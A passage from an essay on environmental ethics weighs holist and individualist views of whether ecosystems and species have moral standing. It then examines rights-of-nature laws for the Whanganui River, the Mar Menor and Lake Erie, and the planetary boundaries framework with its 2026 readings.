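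Callicott had already pointed out that human communities also change, overlap and contain selfish competitors, yet people still have duties to them. Critics reply that shared purposes and a sense of belonging hold human communities together, and that reeds and herons have neither. This reply counts against calling a marsh a community, but it counts less against the claim that people who know they depend on the marsh owe it something, because that claim requires only the people to have a sense of belonging.

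Callicott's revision of Leopold's test to account for a changing world is less successful. It allows people to disturb a biotic community only at normal scales of space and time. This would permit someone to exterminate a species deliberately, as long as extinctions stayed at their natural rate. It would also seem to forbid restoring a whole island within a few years.

### Regan's objection

The best-known objection to the land ethic is that it would allow people to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan called such views "environmental fascism". He argued that if rightness depends on the good of the biotic community, and a rare wildflower contributes more to that good than one human being among billions, then killing the human to save the flower would not be wrong. Regan thought individuals have rights that no benefit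 to a larger whole can override.

The charge had a basis in what defenders of the view wrote. In a 1980 essay, Callicott had used the good of the community as the standard for ranking the worth of its members. Rolston defended the shooting of thousands of feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save a few endangered plant species.

Callicott later replied that the land ethic adds to older duties without replacing them. People belong to families, nations and humanity as well as to biotic communities, and two rules settle most conflicts between the resulting duties. The first gives priority to duties from older and more intimate communities over those from newer and more impersonal ones. The second gives priority to duties based on stronger interests, and it prevails if the rules conflict. Both rules forbid killing a person to save a wildflower. When protecting old forests and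 the spotted owl in the Pacific Northwest threatened loggers' jobs, the first rule favoured the loggers. Callicott held that the second favoured the forest, because loggers could be compensated for lost wages but nothing could make up for an extinction.

This answers Regan's wildflower example, but the goats belong to no intimate human community, so the first rule gives them little protection. Under the second, Callicott would have to weigh a goat's interest in staying alive against the survival of a plant species. That comparison, like the one between the loggers and the forest, assumes that a species or a forest has interests.

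## The view that only the members of a whole matter

Individualists in environmental ethics deny that a species or a forest has interests. They hold that individual people, animals and perhaps plants have moral standing, but that the ecosystems and species they belong to do not. On this view, someone who drains a marsh may wrong the frogs in it and the villagers downstream, but does not wrong the marsh itself.

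The case for individualism usually comes down to an argument like this:

1. People can owe duties directly only to things that have interests.
2. A thing has interests only if its life can go better or worse for it, or at least if it has goals of its own.
3. Ecosystems and species have neither a welfare nor goals of their own.
4. Therefore, people owe no duties directly to ecosystems or species.

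Ethical holists have to reject one of the three premises. Callicott rejects premise 1. In *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable*, he grants that the prevailing moral theory of the twentieth century cannot give standing to collectives, and he derives their standing from human sentiments instead. Other holists accept that duties require interests and try to find interests in the ecosystem.

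### Feinberg on interests

The American philosopher Feinberg (1974) argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that nobody can have a duty to help the Taj Mahal or to avoid hurting it, because it has no good of its own. It would decay if nobody looked after it, and some people may have a duty to maintain it, but its custodians work for the sake of the people who value it. Feinberg thought the same was true of a beautiful wilderness.

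He concluded that only things with interests can have rights, and called this the *interest principle*. He argued that someone else must be able to represent a rights holder, and that a representative cannot speak for the interests of a thing that has none. He also argued that a rights holder must be able to benefit in its own person, which a building cannot.

Feinberg thought that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require something like belief. By this standard, dogs and elephants have interests but redwoods do not. People say that a tree needs water, but they also say that a car needs oil, and running out of oil harms no interest of the car's. People also say that a bush is flourishing when a gardener pinches off its dead flowers to make it bloom again, even though this thwarts its tendency to set seed. Feinberg took this to show that the interests in question are the gardener's.

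Feinberg argued that a species has no interests because it has no beliefs or desires, although individual elephants do have interests. He still held that people have duties to protect threatened species, and that saving a species can matter more than saving a single animal. But he thought people owe those duties to future human beings, who will inherit the planet.

### Goals and by-products

Many individualists find Feinberg's standard too demanding. McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, reconstructs their reasoning, which draws heavily on the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster. Pleasure and pain evolved as signals of whether an animal is getting what it needs. An amoeba also seeks food and avoids danger, but through chemical signals and presumably without feeling anything. If meeting needs is what matters, and feeling is only one way to track whether they are met,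 then amoebas and trees have interests too.

Ecosystems may also meet this lower standard. A forest grows back after a fire, and a lake clears after a storm fills it with silt. An essay published by OpenMind quotes Rolston's description of homeostasis, the maintenance of steady conditions, as the "paramount law in ecological theory". If a tree has an interest in healing a wound, one could ask why a forest would not also have an interest in recovering from a fire.

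Harley Cahen's 1988 paper *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* answered this by distinguishing a system's goals from its by-products. A goal is something the system's own behaviour is directed towards, while a by-product is an incidental effect of what its parts do. Cahen argued that, of the two, only goals can give rise to interests.

Suppose fertilizer washes into a pond and the algae multiply until the water turns green. Water fleas, which graze on algae, then have plenty of food and multiply as well. They eat most of the algae, and then many of them starve. A few weeks later the water is about as clear as before, and the numbers of algae and fleas are back to normal. The pond returns to its earlier state because each alga grows when it can and each flea eats what it finds, though neither they nor the pond are aiming at clear water.

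A tendency to return to a stable state is poor evidence of a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The outcome is predictable in both cases, but only the woodpecker is trying to bring it about.

Applying the distinction requires a test for real goals. According to McShane, individualists such as Gary Varner and Nicholas Agar take theirs from Larry Wright's account of function, which is usually read as explaining functions, such as the heart's, by natural selection. An organism's goals are then the effects for which selection favoured its traits, provided that the traits still have those effects. A pond would have clear water as a goal in this sense only if natural selection had favoured whole ponds whose members kept the water clear over ponds whose members did not. Cahen saw little room for such selection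 in mainstream evolutionary theory. Ecosystems do not reproduce, so they have no offspring to inherit such a trait.

Rolston, though a holist, described the individualist's challenge. An animal's heart, liver, brain and muscles work together, but in a forest young pines smother one another and black walnut trees poison their neighbours. The individualist concludes that the forest's apparent harmony is superficial.

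Some species adapt to one another. As Clark notes, Millstein has argued that coevolution between species gives their traits functions in this evolutionary sense. Nectar, for example, seems to have the function of attracting bees. But this function is directed at the bees, and showing that the meadow has a goal would take a further argument.

Cahen's argument depends on the biological claim that selection among whole communities is not common. If it turned out to be common, some ecosystems would have goals. The argument also depends on explaining goals by selection. On the organizational account, which explains functions by how parts now depend on one another, parts of a bromeliad pool could have functions even if selection had not shaped them. An individualist could reply that a whole can have parts with functions without having a good of its own.

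### Whether selection picks out individuals

McShane argues that natural selection gives individualists no reason to favour organisms over wholes. Individualists assumed that organisms are units of selection and ecosystems are not. Philosophers of biology now separate several roles that the word "unit" used to cover. Genes are copied and passed on. Organisms, groups and perhaps even ecosystems interact with their surroundings in ways that affect which genes spread. Either species or genes accumulate adaptations over time. The individualists' argument requires a role that organisms have and wholes lack, but none of these roles is like that.

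Past selection is also a doubtful guide to what is good for an organism now. A hare whose coat turns white in winter is well hidden in snow, but if the climate warms and snow stops falling, the white coat will help foxes find the hare. On the evolutionary account, turning white would still be one of the hare's interests. McShane also reports a puzzle from John Basl and Ronald Sandler about synthetic organisms. If a laboratory built an exact copy of a wild bacterium, the copy would have no evolutionary past and therefore no interests, although the wild one would have them.

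These objections seriously weaken the version of individualism that includes amoebas and trees, but they do much less to weaken the version based on sentience, the capacity to feel. A dog in pain has a point of view regardless of how biologists describe selection. McShane, like Callicott, compares the human body to an ecosystem, but a person has experiences and a reef, as far as anyone knows, does not. An individualist can therefore adopt the version based on sentience, but would then have to deny that plants have interests.

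McShane concludes that a well-known argument fails to rule out ecosystems having interests, though she does not claim to have shown that they have any. She also concludes that holists still need a non-arbitrary account of what is good for an ecosystem. Donhauser (2016), in *Making Ecological Values Make Sense*, finds no scientifically respectable account of why properties such as biodiversity would benefit an ecosystem. He argues that ecologists who disagree about much else treat ecosystems as networks that result from interactions between organisms, much as an extended family results from interactions between relatives. Henry Gleason, an early critic of the idea that plant communities are organisms, thought the connections were even looser. Even if such a network is real, it does not follow that anything can be good or bad for it.

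### Newman's two routes

In the *Conguillío Statement*, 33 ecologists asked their profession to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. Newman (2026) responds to them in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, the most recent statement of the case that only the members of a whole matter. Newman shares the intuition that ecosystems matter in their own right but doubts that the phrase "intrinsic value" can justify the duties that ecologists derive from it.

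Newman distinguishes a weak sense of intrinsic value from a strong one. In the weak sense, people value a forest for itself, as they might value a painting. Someone who slashes the painting may wrong the people who love it but does not wrong the painting. In the strong sense, the forest's value does not depend on anyone's attitude, and destroying the forest wrongs the forest itself. Newman accepts the weak sense but thinks it gives only limited and indirect reasons for protection. A duty that also binds people who don't care about forests would need the strong sense, and Newman considers two ways to defend that sense.

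One way to argue that ecosystems have moral standing is to extend it to them from sentient beings. Philosophers have grounded the standing of humans and animals in sentience, autonomy, interests or the capacity to flourish. Newman argues that each of these identifies a subject whose life can go well or badly. An ecosystem can work well, for instance by recovering quickly from a drought, but Newman calls this a *functional good* and distinguishes it from welfare. "Integrity" may describe only how well the system works. Anyone who uses it to mean that the system is faring well has to explain how something with no unified subject can do so. The value of the animals in an ecosystem does not establish the ecosystem's own standing, since a whole need not share the properties of its parts.

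The other route is to accept several kinds of intrinsic value, so that people matter because of their welfare and forests because of their integrity. Newman tests this on an imaginary rainforest where managers ban clearing, hunting and resource extraction to preserve the ecosystem for its own sake. For generations, the forest has been an Indigenous community's home, source of food and record of the past. Both the forest and the community have claims based on intrinsic value, and the idea of intrinsic value doesn't determine which should give way. Newman argues that if the community's claim always prevails, the forest's value makes little difference. Otherwise, the forest's defenders must specify which human interests should yield and why.

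Newman's objection to extending standing beyond sentient beings is stronger than the objection that there is no rule for resolving conflicts. Two people's claims can also conflict without a formula to settle the matter, and nobody infers that one of them lacks moral standing. Newman allows that having several kinds of value is not in itself a mistake and that practical judgment can sometimes resolve conflicts. The objection about conflicts is fair to a policy document that appeals to intrinsic value without saying how to weigh it, but less fair to Callicott, who did supply rules of priority. Individualists have a similar problem in the same forest, since hunting harms the animals, and recognizing that both hunters and monkeys have interests does not determine how to weigh them.

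Many holists accept killing animals when the good of an ecosystem requires it, but give human interests priority when that good would require sacrificing humans. *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems*, by the organization Animal Ethics, argues that this is inconsistent, because if the whole really came first, it would come first in both cases. Callicott's answer that duties to nature add to older duties to humans removes the contradiction, but it leaves animals with much less protection than people.

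### A painless extinction

Imagine that the last sixty birds of a species live on a remote island. They are healthy and well fed, but none has any urge to breed. Over twenty years they all die of old age. No bird suffers, and no chick dies, since none hatch, but the species is now extinct.

Feinberg discussed a human version, in which everyone on Earth joins an ascetic religion that forbids sex, and humanity dies out within a few decades. He thought this would be a deeply moving tragedy but would violate no one's rights, because the future people who might have complained would never exist.

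Some philosophers reply that the species itself has a claim. Lawrence Johnson, for example, argues that humans have a responsibility to the good of *Homo sapiens*, as distinct from the good of its members. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, find several difficulties with his argument, many of which would also affect similar arguments for other species. They add that any standing a species did have would be less robust than many supporters suppose.

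An individualist can still object to much of what normally happens in an extinction. If lizards on the island eat fruit from bushes whose seeds only these birds spread, the lizards will eventually go hungry. People who would have enjoyed or studied the birds lose something, and so do their descendants. If the birds had courted, built nests and sat for weeks on eggs that never hatched, their frustration might count too. If a company had made the birds infertile by dumping an untested chemical, it would have taken a serious risk with their health, even if the birds felt nothing.

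But we can imagine a case without any of these features, in which no other animal depends on the birds, people never learn of them, and a visitor causes the extinction on purpose with a painless contraceptive. *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species*, another Animal Ethics essay, holds that any sound reason to preserve a species must relate to the wellbeing of individuals. By that standard, the visitor seems to have done nothing wrong, unless preventing a bird from breeding harms it even when it has no wish to breed. If it does, the visitor would do the same harm by giving the drug to sixty pigeons in a city full of them. Most people would probably think the extinction much worse. The standard also counts against a rescue, because catching the last birds for a breeding programme would frighten them and bring them no benefit.

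For Rolston, this view leaves out the end of a form of life that had renewed itself for thousands of generations. An essay from the Carnegie Council discusses a related proposal by the political theorist Robyn Eckersley, who includes intentional and systematic acts that cause a species' extinction among "crimes against nature". The essay treats these crimes as direct offences against the non-human world, rather than as offences against people through damage to it.

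The extinction case is a harder test for individualism than a better-known thought experiment by Richard Routley, which Attfield describes in *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008). The last man on Earth, about to die, chops down a tree for no good reason. Routley thought this would be wrong. John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested that the man violates a human ideal and so harms himself, while others answered that something must make vandalism wrong in the first place. An individualist who thinks trees have interests can say that the man wronged the tree, but can't give a similar answer in the extinction case, where every organism lives out its natural life.

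Still, intuitions about the birds are weak evidence. Extinctions almost always harm other animals or deprive people of something, and it is hard to set those effects aside when judging an imagined extinction that has neither.

One can also regret the extinction without treating the species as a victim. McShane considers giving up the assumption that whatever is good must be good for someone. The loss of the birds could then be bad even though it was bad for nobody, which is close to what Feinberg thought about the end of humanity. Someone who holds this position has to explain why a variety of species is good when it benefits nothing, and how much suffering it would be right to cause to preserve a species.

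## The view that law can draw the boundary: rivers, forests and lagoons as legal persons

A legislature can protect a forest without deciding whether forests have interests. It can make the forest a legal person, meaning something the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and appoint people to act for it. Supporters often point to companies, which have no natural boundaries. A company may have factories and bank accounts in several countries, and its staff and shareholders come and go. Yet courts rarely struggle to decide whether a particular lorry belongs to it, because a public register records that the company exists and documents establish what it owns. On this view, a lagoon also needs a defined extent, so that people know what they must not damage, but the definition can come from a statute rather than biology.

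The American law professor Christopher Stone, whose essay *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) started the modern debate, saw that people would have to choose how much a legal person such as a river includes. He noted that they might sometimes want to speak of the part of a river inside one jurisdiction, and at other times of the whole river or the water cycle. American law on endangered species involves a similar choice when it protects separate populations of one species.

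The comparison with companies is limited because a river existed before the law. A company has only the parts the law assigns to it, so nobody can draw its boundary in the wrong place. A legal boundary around a river, however, can leave out the aquifer that feeds it. That boundary would not be false, since it is a stipulation, but it might protect very little.

### The Whanganui River

The Whanganui flows for about 290 kilometres from the volcanoes of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled claims that the river's Māori tribes had pursued for generations. The tribes complained in part that colonial law had divided the river. English common law gave the owner of each bank the riverbed as far as the middle of the stream, and a 1903 statute gave the Crown the beds of navigable rivers.

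Section 12 of New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 recognizes the Whanganui River, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including all its physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 makes it a legal person. Metaphysical elements can't be surveyed, so section 12 defines what kind of thing this person is without fixing its boundary.

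Section 7 defines the river's boundaries. The river includes the main body of water, whether it flows continuously or intermittently, and every natural watercourse that runs into it. It also includes lakes and wetlands that connect with these waters only some of the time, the streams that feed them, and the beds of all these waters. The river and its tributaries must lie within the catchment shown on a numbered survey plan. The bed is the land that the water covers at its fullest flow without overtopping the banks, so a gravel bar that lies dry all summer is part of the river, but a flooded paddock is not. The bed also includes the subsoil, attached plants and the airspace above the water, but the section does not list aquifers as part of the river.

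Other sections use other extents, depending on what the extent is for.

| Purpose | Extent | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the legal person | The whole river, mountains to sea, physical and metaphysical | 12 |
| Identifying its waters | Main river, natural tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, and their beds | 7 |
| Guiding public decisions | The river, and activities anywhere in the catchment that affect it | 11 and 15 |
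| Transferring ownership | The Crown-owned parts of the bed, and some other land | 10 |
| Changing existing private property rights in the river, or any rights to water, fish, wildlife or plants | Nothing, unless the Act expressly provides for it | 16 |

Suppose a creek that runs only in winter crosses a hill farm in the catchment. It is a natural watercourse, so it is part of the river and of the indivisible whole. A farmer who owned the land under the creek before 2017 still owns it, and existing rights to draw water or catch fish there remain. But if the farmer applies to discharge effluent into the creek, the officials deciding the application must take the river's legal status into account. They keep their discretion, though section 15 permits them to treat that status as the deciding factor.

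New Zealand's Parliament declared the river indivisible in section 12 and left it divided in section 16, but this need not be inconsistent. Parliament seems to have done this deliberately, because the definition of the river in section 7 does not apply to the part of the Act that transfers the bed. The law also sets different limits for a person depending on the purpose, using the body for assault, the home for burglary and the country of residence for tax, and nobody concludes that the person has no definite identity.

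The more serious worry is that the Act did not stop hydroelectric works from diverting water from the headwaters, which they have done since the 1970s. A river can therefore be a legal person and still lawfully lose much of its water.

### Te Urewera and the Mar Menor

Three years earlier, Parliament had made a legal person of Te Urewera, the mountainous forest that is the homeland of the Tūhoe people. Its extent was much easier to define because it had been a national park of about 2,100 square kilometres, which surveyors had already mapped. Parliament ended its status as a park and transferred the land to the new legal person, so Te Urewera owns itself. Unlike on the Whanganui, the legal person and the land it owns have much the same boundary. That boundary is clear on a map but has little to do with ecology, since birds and deer cross it freely.

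Spain's legislators were more ambitious when they made the Mar Menor a legal person. The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon in the region of Murcia that covers 135 square kilometres and is about 4 metres deep on average. A 22-kilometre sandbar, cut by five channels, separates it from the Mediterranean. The law came from a citizens' initiative and is published in the official gazette, the BOE, as *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre, para el reconocimiento de personalidad jurídica* (2022).

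The legal person is the lagoon together with its basin. Article 1 defines the basin as a sloping plain of 1,600 square kilometres, nearly twelve times the area of the lagoon, and names the mountain ranges that enclose it to the north and south. The basin includes the network of streambeds and wetlands that drain the plain. It also includes four aquifers, identified by geological age, that can affect the lagoon's ecological stability, along with any Mediterranean seawater that seeps into them.

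Including the plain makes sense for protecting the lagoon, because most of the harm starts on the plain. But it means that when fertilizer washes off a lettuce field and feeds a bloom of algae, the damage to the Mar Menor comes from inside the legal person. Someone who watched the legal boundary for intrusions would miss most of the damage. The line in article 1 only identifies what the rights cover, unlike a boundary in Critch's sense.

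Article 2 gives the lagoon and its basin rights to exist and evolve naturally, to protection, to conservation and to restoration. The right to protection means limiting, stopping or refusing to authorize activities that endanger or harm the ecosystem. The right to exist means respect for an "ecological law" that allows the lagoon to exist and regulate itself. The drafters used a theory of self-maintenance to explain what the rights require, although they did not need one to draw the map.

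### Judgment 142/2024

Fifty-two members of parliament from Vox, a right-wing party, asked Spain's Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) to annul the law. They argued that only human beings, alone or in groups, can hold rights of their own. The government's lawyer replied with the company argument, that every legal person is a fiction that acts through human beings and that the legislature may create new kinds. The court upheld the law by seven votes to five in *STC 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024*. The majority reasoned that legal personality differs by nature from human personality, so giving it to a lagoon does not diminish human dignity.

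The challengers also argued that the law was too uncertain, because the concepts in article 2 were so vague that nobody could tell which conduct would infringe the lagoon's rights. The majority replied that the article only declares rights, and that a court must look to rules elsewhere in the legal system to decide whether someone has violated them and what the consequences are. It added that legislators often write laws this way. It declined to examine the complaint that courts might misread the article, which it considered hypothetical.

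Article 4 provides that any violation of the lagoon's rights, which are only vaguely listed, will bring criminal, civil, environmental and administrative liability. The majority held that the article creates no offences or penalties and only refers to those in other laws. At worst the article was superfluous, and the court does not annul laws for that. The majority similarly treated a clause repealing all contrary provisions as a restatement of a general rule in the Civil Code.

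The five dissenters thought this evaded the question. In Spain, this kind of challenge always concerns a law in the abstract, before anyone has applied it, so if the complaint about article 2 was hypothetical, every such complaint would be. They accepted that vagueness is a matter of degree and that courts can interpret imprecise terms, but considered article 2 too vague to meet the minimum standard. They also pointed out that the law doesn't say whether the new legal person belongs to public or private law, which determines many of the rules that apply to it.

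The dissenters' best example concerns farmers. A regional law of 2020 allows limited farming around the lagoon. Even limited farming plausibly poses a "risk" to the ecosystem, and article 2 forbids authorities to authorize activities that pose one. The dissenters complained that neither the Mar Menor law nor the majority settles whether farmers who obey the regional law are now liable under article 4. They also noted that article 2 makes governments and local residents responsible for restoration, which could be read as relieving the polluters of responsibility. In their view, the legislature could simply have made the Mar Menor a national park.

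The majority's answer is coherent, but it has a drawback. The law is certain enough if nobody can break article 2 without also breaking some other rule, but only because article 2 then adds few prohibitions of its own. If it does forbid things that other laws allow, the ordinary courts will have to answer the farmers' question case by case.

### The Lake Erie Bill of Rights

In August 2014, toxins from an algal bloom in Lake Erie left about half a million people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for three days. In February 2019 the city's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". Any corporation or government that violated this right committed an offence punishable by the maximum fine. It was also strictly liable for the harm, so a farm could owe damages even if it had taken every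 care.

A family farm that spread fertilizer in the watershed sued the day after the vote. In February 2020, federal judge Jack Zouhary struck the measure down. He found no guidance in the text on what conduct would infringe the lake's right to flourish, or on how a prosecutor, judge or jury would decide. Catching fish, pulling up weeds, irrigating a field or removing an invasive species might all be violations. He concluded that the drafters had avoided the hard choices between protecting the environment and allowing economic activity.

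Zouhary also found that the city had exceeded its powers. Lake Erie borders four American states and Canada, and Toledo had tried to override Ohio law to protect the whole lake. He added that a carefully drafted city law against water pollution could be valid, and gave the example of Madison, Wisconsin, which had restricted fertilizers containing phosphorus within its limits and successfully defended the restriction in court.

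### Why one definition held and the other failed

How the boundary was drawn explains little of this. Toledo's text defined the lake's ecosystem as all the natural water features, communities of organisms, soil, and land and water subsystems that belong to the lake and its watershed. Article 2 of the Spanish law describes the Mar Menor in almost the same words, and the lagoon's right "to evolve naturally" also closely matches Toledo's wording. The Spanish description is more detailed and names mountains and aquifers. But a watershed is fairly definite, and Zouhary objected that nobody could tell what the rights forbade. The Spanish dissenters did not object to the boundary either, and even relied on it to argue that the whole area lies inside one region and that the national parliament had taken over the region's powers.

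The penalties probably mattered more. Toledo attached fines and strict liability directly to the undefined right, so a farmer had reason to fear liability under the text itself. On the majority's reading, Spain's law sets no penalties of its own, and other statutes determine what counts as an offence. The Whanganui Act is even further from Toledo's approach, because it leaves existing rights unchanged and works mainly through officials who already have the power to decide.

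Authority also mattered, since a national parliament can legislate for a lagoon inside its territory but a city cannot legislate for a watershed that covers parts of five states and Ontario. Basing legal boundaries on natural ones therefore has a real disadvantage, because the more closely a boundary follows the water, the more likely it is to extend beyond the territory of whoever drew it.

Spain's law also sets up a scientific committee to identify indicators of the lagoon's condition, while Toledo's had nothing comparable. The Constitutional Court did not base its answer on the committee, so the committee may help the law work better but not explain why it survived in court.

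Two cases from different legal systems cannot establish a rule for drafting. American judges readily strike down laws that don't give people fair warning of what is forbidden. Spain's Constitutional Court leaves drafting faults to the legislature unless they cause serious confusion. Five of its twelve judges thought the faults in the Mar Menor law did, and if one more had agreed, that law might have failed too.

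A statute can give a lagoon an extent as definite as a company's, but the analogy with companies fails when it comes to establishing harm. A company can usually show a loss from its accounts, while a map of a lagoon doesn't show whether the lagoon has been harmed. Somebody has to decide how much nitrate is too much, or how much farming is compatible with natural evolution. The Spanish law leaves much of that decision to other statutes, and Toledo's law left it to whichever judge heard the case.

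### The movement in 2026

The movement for the rights of nature began with local laws in the United States. *The Rights of Nature*, by the Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights, a campaign group, dates the earliest to 2006, when the borough of Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, passed one against the dumping of toxic waste. More than three dozen American communities have since passed such laws. Emergence Magazine's *more than human rights* counts around 500 initiatives in 44 countries since 1990, but these include policy documents and non-binding declarations, so the number of enforceable laws is smaller.

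Many of the most prominent legal texts contain no map. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature as a whole. Panama's 2022 law, according to Grist's *It’s Tuesday, March 1, and Panama just recognized nature’s “right to exist”*, recognizes the natural world as a "unique, indivisible, and self-regulating community of living beings". Nature as a whole needs no boundary because no river or forest lies outside it. But every dispute concerns a particular place, so judges have to identify the entity once a case reaches them. As the dissenters in Spain noted, Ecuador's Constitutional Court recognized mangroves as holders of rights in 2021 and, two months later, applied the constitution to Los Cedros, a protected forest. Leaving the boundary to judges is more flexible than a list of mountain ranges, but a mining company may not learn what the protected entity is until the court has ruled.

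International bodies have begun to adopt the general version. *Nature has rights, declares one of the world’s highest courts*, from the environmental law organization CIEL, reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognized nature's rights in a July 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. The court described ecosystems as having a right to exist, regenerate and maintain their life cycles.

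Panama is trying to build a coalition of states behind a Universal Declaration of the Rights of Nature. Weekly Voice's *Panama and For Nature Sign Strategic Agreement Advancing Universal Declaration* (2026), a press release, announced in April that the government would pursue the declaration at the United Nations with the group For Nature. In September, President José Raúl Mulino asked other leaders at the General Assembly to support it. Surma reports in *At the UN, Panama Champions a Universal Declaration* (2026) that the text would not be binding. Surma describes Mulino as centre-right, whereas Ecuador adopted its constitution during what Tanasescu describes as a regional shift to the left.

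Opponents have also been active, particularly in the United States. Ohio's legislature barred lawsuits on behalf of ecosystems in 2019, while the Lake Erie case was still in court. In 2020 Florida stopped its local governments from granting rights to nature, and in 2024 Utah prohibited legal personhood for land, plants and bodies of water.

In *Rights of Nature*, Smith (2026) predicts that such rights would turn ordinary development into endless litigation, since most schemes would let anyone sue. This worry is reasonable for a right that covers all of nature, and to some extent for the Mar Menor, because the Spanish law also lets anyone sue. It applies much less to the Whanganui Act, under which two appointed guardians exercise the river's rights.

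Smith also objects that technical environmental standards would move important economic decisions from elected lawmakers to lawyers and officials. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that these laws are too vague, because technical standards are the obvious way to make them precise. Legislators could meet both objections by setting the limits themselves, as Madison did with phosphorus. They would then have to vote openly on how much pollution a lake must tolerate.

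## The view that limits should replace boundaries: the planetary boundaries framework

Madison restricted phosphorus without deciding where its lakes end or whether they have rights. The planetary boundaries framework, which a group of Earth scientists proposed in 2009, takes a similar approach to the whole planet. It sets limits on nine processes that affect how stable and habitable the Earth is, including climate change, deforestation and ozone depletion.

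A planetary boundary is usually an upper limit on a measurable quantity, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. In a few cases it is a lower limit, such as the one on the share of the world's original forest that must remain standing. It is not a boundary in Critch's sense, because it has no inside or outside and nothing passes through it.

### How researchers set a limit

The method of Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, has four steps:

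1. Choose a process that could push the Earth out of the conditions of the Holocene, the stable period of about 11,700 years in which farming and cities developed.
2. Choose a *control variable*, a quantity that tracks the process and that people can measure.
3. Estimate the range of values over which the risk of serious or irreversible change rises.
4. Set the limit at the cautious end of that range.

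Later assessments call the other end of the range the high-risk line. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) lists computer models, possible tipping points and departures from Holocene conditions among the evidence for the third step. The fourth step is deciding how much risk to accept, and people with the same evidence could reasonably decide differently.

### Carbon dioxide

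Before the industrial revolution, the air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Rockström and colleagues relied partly on evidence that, in the distant past, the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. They set the limit at 350 ppm because the true figure might be that low. The concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has now reached 426, as Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*. It is now about three quarters of the way from the limit to the high-risk line of 450 ppm.

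Climate change has a second control variable, *radiative forcing*, which measures the extra energy that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. Its limit is 1, its high-risk line is 1.5 and the latest reading is 3.1. By this measure the world is far beyond the high-risk line, but by the first it has not reached it. A standard approximation for the forcing from carbon dioxide alone helps to explain the difference:

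forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / 280)

Here C is the concentration in ppm. At 426 ppm the formula gives about 2.2 watts per square metre, and other gases such as methane account for most of the rest. But at 450 ppm it gives about 2.5, well above 1.5. The two high-risk lines therefore match only if something offsets about 1 watt per square metre. The cooling effect of air pollution offsets part of that. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate change as high-risk, which fits the forcing but not the concentration.

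### Biosphere integrity

The framework measures the condition of the living world in two ways. One is the extinction rate, measured in extinctions per million species-years. Following 10,000 species for a century amounts to a million species-years. There are roughly 11,000 bird species, so about 11 would die out per century at the limit of 10, and about 110 at the high-risk line of 100. Rockström and colleagues had no known threshold on which to base the limit. They estimated the natural rate at no more than about 1, set the limit at 10, and treated it as preliminary.

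An extinction rate is a poor measure of how much life remains in a place. In 2015 Will Steffen and colleagues added an index comparing the abundance of wild species with what it would be without human disturbance. They set the limit at 90 per cent, but the uncertainty range extended down to 30 per cent. In 2023 Katherine Richardson and colleagues replaced the index with the human share of plant growth.

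This share includes what people harvest and the growth they prevent by changing the land. Suppose a natural grassland produces 10 tonnes of plant matter a year. A farmer ploughs it and grows a crop that produces 8 tonnes, of which the farmer harvests 5. The human share is 7 tonnes, or 70 per cent, because 2 tonnes no longer grow and 5 leave the field. The global limit is 10 per cent of pre-industrial growth, and the high-risk line is 20 per cent.

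Sakschewski and colleagues put the global share at 30 per cent in 2025. *A Living Field Guide* (2026), by Globaïa, which produces the visual companion to the annual assessments, puts it at 21 per cent for 2026. The drop reflects a rescaling, not a real fall of almost a third in people's share within a year. Globaïa warns in *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) that each edition rescales its readings, so a figure can change because the science has changed. This change moved the world from far above the high-risk line to just above it.

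A global average also does not show where the losses are. Stenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, used a vegetation model to map the human share and a measure of ecological disruption in cells half a degree wide, for every year since 1600. They found critical losses on more than half of the world's land. In PIK's *Biointegrity data viewer*, which displays the maps, the two thresholds for the human share are 5 and 23 per cent, so the 2026 average of 21 per cent would be below the upper one.

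### From three limits crossed to seven

Rockström and colleagues put numbers on seven of the nine limits and called these numbers "rough, first estimates only". They judged that the world had crossed three limits, for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The 2015 revision listed four as crossed, adding the clearing of forests, and made climate and biosphere integrity the two core limits. The 2023 revision was the first to assess all nine and listed six as crossed, adding fresh water and "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) has published an annual assessment since 2024, and its 2025 edition added ocean acidification as the seventh.

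The count is still seven in the newest edition, *Planetary Health Check 2026*, by Caesar, Sakschewski and colleagues (2026). The readings below are for 2026 and also appear in Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026). The limits for fresh water, nutrients and the ocean are from the 2025 edition.

| Process | Control variable | Limit | High-risk line | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide, ppm | 350 | 450 | 426 |
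| | Radiative forcing, watts per square metre | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | 100 | About 100 |
| | Human share of plant growth | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Land use | Original forest remaining | At least 78% | 54% | 64% |
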